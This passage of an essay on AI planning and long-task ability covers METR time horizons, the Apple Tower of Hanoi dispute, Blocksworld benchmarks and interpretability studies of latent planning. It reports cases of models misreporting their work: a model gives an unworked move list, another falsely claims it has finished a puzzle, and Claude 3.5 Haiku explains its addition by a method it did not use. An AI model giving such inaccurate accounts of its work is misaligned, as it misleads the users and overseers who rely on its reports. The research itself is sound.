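The two approaches differ clearly only on the longest tasks, of which METR has the fewest. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares them and notes that METR's curve is more flexible because its steepness is also fitted for each model. In its research note, METR also tried a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival times that includes the constant failure rate as a special case. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as METR's usual curve.

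The 80% horizons are less favourable to Ord. By his ratio, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, but METR's fit gives only a little over one. Part of the gap arises because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted logistic curve too shallow. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2, which is closer to Ord's ratio but still below it.

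METR's results for GPT-5 more directly test whether every minute of work carries the same risk of failure in every task. If it did, GPT-5's chance of solving a task that takes people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to its horizon, would be between about 40% and 63%. In six runs, it would then both pass and fail at least once on more than nine in ten of these tasks. METR found such mixed results on only about a third of them, while GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved about a third.

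This rules out a single failure rate for all tasks, but a different rate for each task could still fit. Suppose the agent's half-life is 20 hours for a third of tasks, 2 hours for another third and 12 minutes for the rest. On two-hour tasks, its chances of success would be 93%, 50% and 0.1%, a pattern much like GPT-5's. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 1 hour 42 minutes and its 80% horizon about 13 minutes, roughly an eighth as long. Ord's ratio of 0.32 is therefore too high when tasks vary this much.

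The 99% horizon is even less certain. The METR author estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no agent could score 99%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. The 35 minutes calculated above is therefore an extrapolation that nobody can check against METR's suite.

For someone using an agent, the split in GPT-5's results matters more than the exact curve. A second attempt may well succeed at a task the agent sometimes solves, but it will probably fail at one the agent never solves. The agent seems to lack something those tasks require, and what it lacks has little to do with how long they take.

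### What human working time measures

A task can take a person ten hours because it needs an idea that comes slowly, because it has many ordinary steps, or because the person has to read a manual first. A task's length on METR's scale may therefore reflect any mix of difficulty, persistence and missing knowledge.

Gaps in knowledge slow a language model much less than they slow a person. A newcomer may spend a morning learning a programming library that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. METR remarks that agents need to look up fewer things, which suggests that people spend some of the measured hours on this kind of reading. An agent that skips the reading shows built-in knowledge, which is not evidence of intelligence under Chollet's definition.

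Still, human time predicts which software tasks are hard for AI. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks using only which models passed them, and compared this with human times in METR's data. The logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. That is a strong relationship, but METR's tasks range from about a second to more than 20 hours, and almost any sensible measure would separate the two ends. Human time predicts much less within a narrow range, as GPT-5's mixed results on tasks of similar length show.

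Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost as METR assumes outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the version of METR's method they used for comparison.

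OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance software jobs with real prices, which ought to reflect the hours people need to do them. But the METR author reports that a job's price did not correlate with whether a model could do it, and does not know why.

A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, like the hundred unrelated log-in faults, are not a long task by METR's standard, because a thousand people could work on them at once. Searching ten million words for a few facts could be divided up in the same way. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

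If a thousand separate one-hour problems were counted as a single task, an agent that solves 90% of such problems would have almost no chance of completing it (about 1 in 10^46), so a useful agent would look hopeless. An agent that solves 99.99% would complete it about nine times out of ten and get a 1,000-hour horizon for consistency alone, without having to connect one hour's work with the next.

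Ord's model treats a long task as a chain of separate risks, but METR tries to exclude tasks with that structure. When early decisions constrain later ones, the risk of failure should change during the task. In writing a compiler, for example, a bad initial design makes failure more likely in every later hour, and a good set of tests makes it less likely. If agents did fail at a constant rate on such work, it would suggest either that these effects roughly cancel out or that the steps in METR's long tasks depend on each other less than they seem to.

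### Does the trend show growing general ability?

The best argument that completing long tasks shows intelligence starts with the growth of the time horizon, from minutes for GPT-4 to about a working week for the models of late 2026. Debugging an unfamiliar system for hours requires reading code, forming guesses, testing them and remembering the results, and it is hard to see how an agent could get much better at all this through one narrow trick. Memorization is also an unlikely explanation, since METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private and most models score about the same when the public ones are excluded. The models are general-purpose systems that nobody built for METR's suite. METR also found similar exponential growth in other domains, although from very different starting points.

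Kwa and colleagues also argued that a system able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, because it could complete any task that people can finish, however long. So anyone who expects AI to reach general human ability should also expect the horizon to grow without limit, and eventually faster than exponentially.

A general intelligence would have a very long horizon on software tasks, but a long horizon does not show general intelligence, because a system that was extremely good at software and poor at most other things might have one too. Developers have strong reasons to build such a system. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted those areas, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. The METR author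 argues that any task a program can mark can also become training material, so it is hard to write such tasks without overestimating how models perform in real work.

METR's own results provide some support for this worry. In the 2025 paper, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and in later work their scores fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. (METR's November tasks that require judgement, and AI companies' data on their own staff's work, point the same way, while the investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of the chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice.)

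*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises another objection, that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Without such units, a tenfold longer horizon doesn't show a tenfold increase in ability, or an increase of any particular size. Models could, for example, improve very little and still pass quickly through the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. The objection applies to claims about how fast general ability is growing, but not to the fact that agents now finish software tasks that were far beyond them two years ago.

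The trend is therefore strong evidence that agents are becoming more capable across a broad class of software work, but weaker evidence about work that nobody can score automatically. A single time horizon, however long, is little evidence of general ability. The evidence would be stronger if horizons also rose quickly in fields that developers had not trained for, and if horizons on tasks such as using a screen or making coffee caught up with those on software.

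Even then, the number would become harder to interpret as it grew. People who work on something for three years talk to colleagues, report to a manager and change their plans when someone objects. METR's author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person if it got the same feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. The author says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involves working with a person at length.

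## Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld

METR's tasks mix planning with execution, so you can't tell from a pass or a fail which was responsible. Puzzles with exact rules make it easier to separate them. In the Tower of Hanoi, the plan is short, and the tester can make the execution as long as they like. Blocksworld requires more planning, and researchers can disguise it so that a solver has to work from the rules.

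### A short plan with many moves

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with discs stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move ten discs, the player moves the top nine to the middle peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the nine on top of it. The minimum number of moves for *n* discs is therefore twice the minimum for *n* − 1 discs, plus one, which comes to 2^*n* − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

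Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, but the plan stays the same. A solver doesn't even need to look ahead, because a rule gives every move. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, shows which disc to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disc moves. The smallest disc always travels round the pegs in the same direction, and any other disc has only one legal place to go.

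*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, made the Tower of Hanoi famous among AI commentators in June 2025. It used the puzzle, along with jumping checkers, a river crossing and a form of Blocksworld, to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate working before they answer. The researchers compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with counterparts that answer directly, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had no tools and had to write out every move, usually within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. An unnecessarily long solution counted as a success, but a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

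On easy puzzles, the models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better, but the reasoning models were ahead on moderately hard ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight discs. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent, making more than a hundred correct moves with ten discs but going wrong before the fiftieth with twelve.

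Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The same thing happened with the jumping checkers, whose solution is less well known.

The Apple team concluded that these models do not develop reasoning that generalises. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated the study as further evidence that language models cannot reason reliably beyond the kinds of example they were trained on. But the models failed even when they were given the method. This is evidence that they executed it poorly, and it leaves open whether they could have found the plan themselves.

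### Which criticisms of the Apple study hold

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply. Lawsen wrote it with Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, and later described it as a joke filled with errors, The Decoder reports. Its objections still need answers because more careful critics raised them too.

The complaint about the river crossings is correct. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Six or more pairs cannot all get across if the boat has three seats, yet Shojaee and colleagues had set such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. They removed these cases in a revised version and replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though three pairs can cross in only 11 moves.

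*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only on solvable crossings, and it did much better. It had little trouble with a two-seat boat, which Apple had used for three pairs. The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. The model got a hundred pairs across in a four-seat boat but struggled most with five pairs in a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

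Output limits don't fully explain the models' collapse on Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. Thirteen discs would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write, but eight discs need only about 2,600. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the output limit, and suggests that the models stopped early even though they had room to continue.

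There is some evidence for that on larger puzzles. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* repeated the test with nine or more discs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that a full solution would take too many tokens. It gave the correct method and then an incorrect list of moves that it had not worked through. This probably explains why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which Apple had treated as a sign of a fundamental limit. It does not explain the failures at eight discs, where the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found no truncated answers when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models on the puzzle.

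Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the discs' current positions. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more discs, so the length of a single answer can't be the whole problem. However, asking in stages doesn't reduce the total number of moves the model has to get right, so accumulated slips and a faulty plan could explain the result equally well.

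Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs. The models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the standard program is probably in the training data, and they compare the critics to a student who complains about having to do integrals by hand when software can do them. Since the models could write the program, not knowing the method cannot explain their failures. But the puzzle is a common exercise in programming courses, so reproducing the standard program doesn't show that a model can work out a plan.

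### Giving the model the plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several five-letter words. On each turn, it is given a word and adds that word's number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the turns "apple", "chair", "apple" should produce totals of 12, −18 and −6.

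All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when they had to answer directly, even the best of them, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge.

The models also became less accurate on later turns, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. To find out why accuracy fell, they edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on that turn. The more errors it contained, the more often they got turn 100 wrong, and making the model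 larger did not help. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

Ord's half-life assumes that the risk of a fatal mistake stays constant, but here each mistake raised the risk of the next. But when Qwen3 wrote out its working before each answer, its accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the record also helped the models that answered directly. A harness that shortens an agent's record could therefore improve its execution without changing the model, if it removes the mistakes and keeps what the agent needs.

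In another experiment, the models had to add up the values of many words in a single request. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because a real agent has many possible actions and often several good plans.

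They interpret Apple's result as a failure of execution because the models followed the plan for many moves and so must have known it. But a correct start doesn't show that a model knew the whole plan, because the first 31 moves for eight discs are the complete solution for five discs with two pegs swapped, which a model could have memorised.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) labelled ten discs in a random order, which made memorised solutions useless. They also gave the models the binary rule, so the models didn't have to work out a method. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became less accurate as the number of moves increased. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors in attention, the mechanism a network uses to pick out the earlier tokens (pieces of text) that matter for the next one. These errors build up until the model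 produces a wrong token.

Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such directions, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. Suppose accuracy is 50% at a certain length. It is then 94% at half that length, 16% at twice the length and 4% at four times the length. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves in a full Tower of Hanoi, so these four figures could belong to puzzles with, say, six, seven, eight and nine discs. A chart of them would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning, although nothing had happened except a steady accumulation of noise.

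The formula fitted most of the eight kinds of task that Raju and Netrapalli tried, but a good fit does not prove that attention errors are the cause. The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. It did fit when the prompt specified one method of adding, which suggests that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

If models fail at long puzzles because small errors accumulate, catching those errors should let them succeed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gave the twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. Each request covered one move and contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other, discarding any that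 were too long or in the wrong format. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Much of the system's success came from voting. The model makes roughly one error in a thousand moves, so a single run of a million moves would almost certainly fail. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion if the mistakes are independent. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy because they wanted to study execution by itself. Their system therefore did no planning in completing one of the longest tasks anyone has given a language model.

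### Blocksworld under other names

Blocksworld is a better test of whether a model can find a plan. A robot hand can lift one block at a time, if nothing is on top of it, and put it on the table or on another block. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The right plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. If the solver instead puts A on B as soon as A is clear, it achieves half of the goal but has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. To avoid this, the solver has to consider what each move will prevent later.

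*PlanBench* (2022), by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, is a collection of such problems for language models. It includes Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version that keeps the same rules but renames the actions and conditions. In the plain version, the hand can lift a block if the hand is empty and the block is clear. In the disguised version, this might become a rule that you can "attack" an object if there is "harmony" and the object is "sleepy". If putting one block on another is renamed "feasting", the plan "lift B, put B on C" becomes "attack B, feast B on C".

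The new names don't change the problem, so a solver that works from the rules will find the same plan with either set. The language model in the earlier colour experiment could likewise name colours after researchers had rotated the whole scheme. But "attack" and "feast" won't help a solver that relies on remembered text about blocks and towers, so the difference between the two scores gives some idea of how much a model depends on familiar words. People would probably also find the disguised version harder to keep in mind, so the difference doesn't measure recall alone.

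Early models did badly even without the disguise, and GPT-4 failed to do well on most of the Blocksworld tests in PlanBench. By September 2024, the best model without reasoning training, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but such models solved at most a few per cent of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better on both. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati report in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that it solved 97.8% of 600 plain problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) gives its best score on Mystery Blocksworld as 52.8%, and its score when random strings replaced the names as 37.3%.

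These problems were small, with three to five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps, and o1-preview's accuracy dropped quickly on larger ones. It also took between 40 seconds and nearly two minutes per problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches systematically through sequences of actions, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems. They created 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had up to 30 minutes for each task. The team later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, to the comparison:

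| Solver | Plain tasks solved (of 360) | Renamed tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won one of the competition's tracks in 2023, on the plain tasks and nearly matched it on the tasks where names were replaced with random strings. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a problem about lifts, which is longer than the solution to a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi. Language models can now produce long correct plans by themselves, but they use far more computing power than the classical planners, which usually needed only seconds on one processor.

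Gemini's written working shows that it often recognised the renamed puzzles from their structure. For example, it inferred that a game of pushing things around a grid must be Sokoban. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, so it could have drawn on remembered advice about them. It never recognised the other four, but it still solved 134 tasks in them, compared with 141 before the renaming, so recognition cannot explain most of its success.

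Some of the plans needed less foresight than their length suggests. In Blocksworld, Gemini often unstacked every block onto the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This always works because no block has to go under another one later. A solver that knows this method can handle hundreds of blocks while hardly looking ahead, so the problem becomes mostly a test of execution, like the Tower of Hanoi. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

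In Sokoban, a box pushed into the wrong corner cannot be moved out, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the plain Sokoban tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. But in Floortile, where robots that paint floor tiles can also trap themselves, Gemini solved 25 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 21. Gemini can therefore succeed even where no simple recipe exists.

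Models can also act in Blocksworld through tools and see the results, which is how *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) tested an agent built on OpenAI's o3. The agent solved between 60% and 80% of the solvable scenarios and correctly identified every impossible one. Recognising an impossible task is useful in an agent, but Apple's original scoring of its river-crossing puzzles gave no credit for it.

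### Kambhampati's objection

Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, was the most prominent critic of the idea that language models plan. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he described the models as "giant non-veridical memories", meaning that they store an enormous amount but don't reproduce it faithfully. He called what they do "universal approximate retrieval" and wrote that he had seen no compelling reason to believe that they plan in the normal sense. The near-zero scores on Mystery Blocksworld were good evidence for this view at the time.

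He and his colleagues revised their assessment when the scores changed. They wrote that o1 far surpassed earlier language models, and they treated reasoning models as a separate kind of system whose planning ability still had to be tested. His more recent criticism concerns the intermediate steps these models write out. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from his group, warns that calling this text "thinking" can give people false confidence in a model. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which deleting half of this text barely affected a model's performance.

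So Kambhampati now focuses less on whether the models can produce correct plans and more on how they produce them. The new objection also weakens some of the evidence on both sides of the Apple dispute. Shojaee and colleagues analysed the written working to find out where reasoning breaks down, and Corrêa and colleagues used it to identify Gemini's strategies. If the text doesn't reliably reflect what produced the answer, neither analysis can be conclusive. The verified plans are still correct, but researchers have to look inside the network to learn whether the model represented later steps while choosing earlier ones.

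### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish between competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Noam Chomsky popularized the distinction in the 1960s. Someone who gets lost in a long sentence still knows English grammar. The distinction also applies to a model that can state the method for the Tower of Hanoi but makes a mistake at move 40.

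But the distinction could excuse every failure as "only performance". To be worth taking seriously, the excuse should name an obstacle, and the model should succeed once that obstacle is removed. Output length fails this test at eight discs, because Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed with shorter requests. Randomness fails it too. Language models usually choose each token partly by chance, but DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight discs when Shojaee and colleagues removed the chance element. The accumulation of slips passes, because a small model made a million correct moves once every move had its own request and vote. Meyerson and colleagues also gave that model the strategy, but Apple had found that supplying the strategy made no difference by itself.

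Successes need the same scrutiny, since a model may succeed through a different ability from the one being tested. A program for the Tower of Hanoi can come from memory, and a hundred pairs can cross a river in a four-seat boat by repeating one pattern of trips. A tester can check for this by changing the puzzle so that the other ability is no longer enough, for example by forbidding direct moves between the first and third pegs. The standard program would then make illegal moves, and the minimum would rise from 2^*n* − 1 moves to 3^*n* − 1. A model that adapted its method would give better evidence of planning than one that solved the original puzzle with more discs.

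We can fairly ask whether we would judge a person with pen and paper by the same rule. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* says its writer would almost certainly make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves, and would write a script instead. mathbabe's *We Should Not Describe LRMs as Thinking* (2025) instead compares the models unfavorably with a 16-year-old who needed about a minute to get his bearings in the puzzle. According to the post, the models trained on thousands of explanations and never had the "aha" moment of understanding. But many people who grasp the idea would still fail to write out a thousand moves without a mistake.

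Apple's scoring gave no partial credit. A teacher who found a mistake at move 40 would normally give some marks for the method, and might ask the student to explain it or to continue from a corrected position. By that standard, the models of early 2025 knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but were bad at carrying out the solution.

Some of the models' mistakes are still worrying. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how a small version of Qwen3 made 22 correct moves with seven discs and then put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. It continued with invalid moves for another forty steps and stated in its output at move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. A person who drew the pegs after each move would probably notice a large disc on a small one, and a model can also keep track of the discs in its written working. The model was therefore not just executing moves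 unreliably but also failing to check them against the state of the puzzle, which is a serious weakness in any long task.

The pen-and-paper rule also excludes looking for a better tool, which a person would normally do. A coding agent can write a script and run it, as the essay's author would. How much credit the model then deserves is a separate question, but slips over hundreds of moves no longer matter much, and success depends mainly on whether the agent can find the right method.

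## Rhymes, taxi routes and planning inside the network

Researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token in a text, to find out whether it represents later steps while it chooses earlier ones. They can train a small program called a probe to read a fact from these numbers, such as which word will end the next line of a poem. They can also change the numbers and watch what the model does, which is a stronger test because a model may carry information that it never uses.

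Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its future outputs, but the model doesn't need to plan anything. They therefore count a model as planning only if a representation inside it causes it to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning).

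### A rabbit at the end of the line

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since language models write one token at a time, the researchers expected it to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a final word that rhymed and made sense.

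To trace what happened, the researchers used a second network that approximately reproduces Claude's computations with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyme. Working back from "rabbit", they found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". So the model seems to have written "like" partly because it would lead to "rabbit".

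The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in Claude, and the model changed the middle of the line so that it led to "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the line ended in "green". These changes worked only at the line-break token. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. One of these began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and its second line normally ended in "night". With "green" injected, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which spoils the rhyme but still leads naturally to the new word.

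That is planning, though only over one line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some or the model doesn't always plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes.

### Planning in other models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen3 models of five sizes, beginning with an easier task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The largest model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made it less likely to write "an".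 Amplifying such features in the medium-sized models corrected many of their mistakes.

The researchers found much less planning with couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model usually started the second line without a planned last word, then looked back near the end for the sound it had to match. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it did plan forward. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme prepared for it no better than the original words had.

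Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the change had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Their rhymes still depended on the last word of the first line. Probes alone would have suggested that all three models had a plan at the line break. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one.

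Training may favor planning more strongly in models that run long tasks. Hanna and Ameisen note that in ordinary training on text, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" and continues from there. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own attempts has to continue from its own mistakes. It is only a hypothesis that this leads to more planning, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train agents.

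*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied an agent that moves through a grid towards a goal. Probes found a rough map of the agent's position and the goal, along with plans several actions long, and the agent mostly acted in line with them. Navigating a grid is closer to a real task than writing a couplet, but the probe evidence does not show that the plans caused the actions.

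Agents usually do most of their visible planning in writing, but that text may not show what drives their actions. Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch between Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation and its explanation when they asked it to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92 while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one. It had learnt to add and to explain addition separately. That explanation came after the answer, whereas an agent writes its plan before acting. The plan then becomes part of the agent's prompt, so it can influence what follows. In the running-total experiment, written reasoning clearly had an influence, since writing out its working kept Qwen3 accurate even when all its earlier answers were wrong. In other research, however, deleting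 half of a model's reasoning barely changed its performance. A written plan is therefore only a reasonable first guess about what drives an agent.

### A map of Manhattan

A planner needs some idea of where its actions will lead. Street maps are convenient for studying this because researchers can compare what a network has learnt with the real streets. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the networks never saw a map. Some learnt from shortest routes and others from random walks.

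Nearly every next turn the networks proposed was legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

Legal moves can be weak evidence, though. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore used a harder test, which compares two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. A network with a good map should accept the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained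 streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets.

The problem showed up when the researchers forced detours. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network did much better, still producing 97% valid routes when half of its turns were detours and 74% when three quarters were.

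Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks had not recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. To check whether the network used this information, they "teleported" the taxi by replacing the activation pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another. Both intersections were one move from the destination, but in different directions. For 94% of the intersections tested, the network made the right move for the new position in more than half of the trials. They also found a "goal compass", which represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant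 places.

The implied map looked strange because the network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On long, unusual routes, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups are harmless. But forced detours create the kind of route on which serious mix-ups occur.

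When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct position signal, the network's success on their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This improvement supports their diagnosis, although more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

Their defense of the map does not extend to the network trained on shortest routes. They could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in their version of that network, and it failed every ride in the detour test. So the training that produced the best routes on ordinary trips also produced the worst map, which a comparison on ordinary trips alone would not have revealed.

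The original study also tested language models. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed who sat where. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 on the consistency test. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result may not apply to newer ones. The taxi case also suggests caution, because inconsistent answers can come from a faulty picture of the situation or from trouble using a good one, and behaviour alone may not reveal which.

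### Kepler without Newton

A network can also have an accurate picture that is too narrow. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the paths of the planets by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

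The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then trained it briefly on some examples of the gravitational force on planets and had it predict the rest. A network that already represented masses and distances should have learnt this easily, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described those predictions, they got a different absurd one for each of five groups of solar systems. In one, the force depended on a mass but not on distance. The same search found Newton's law when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

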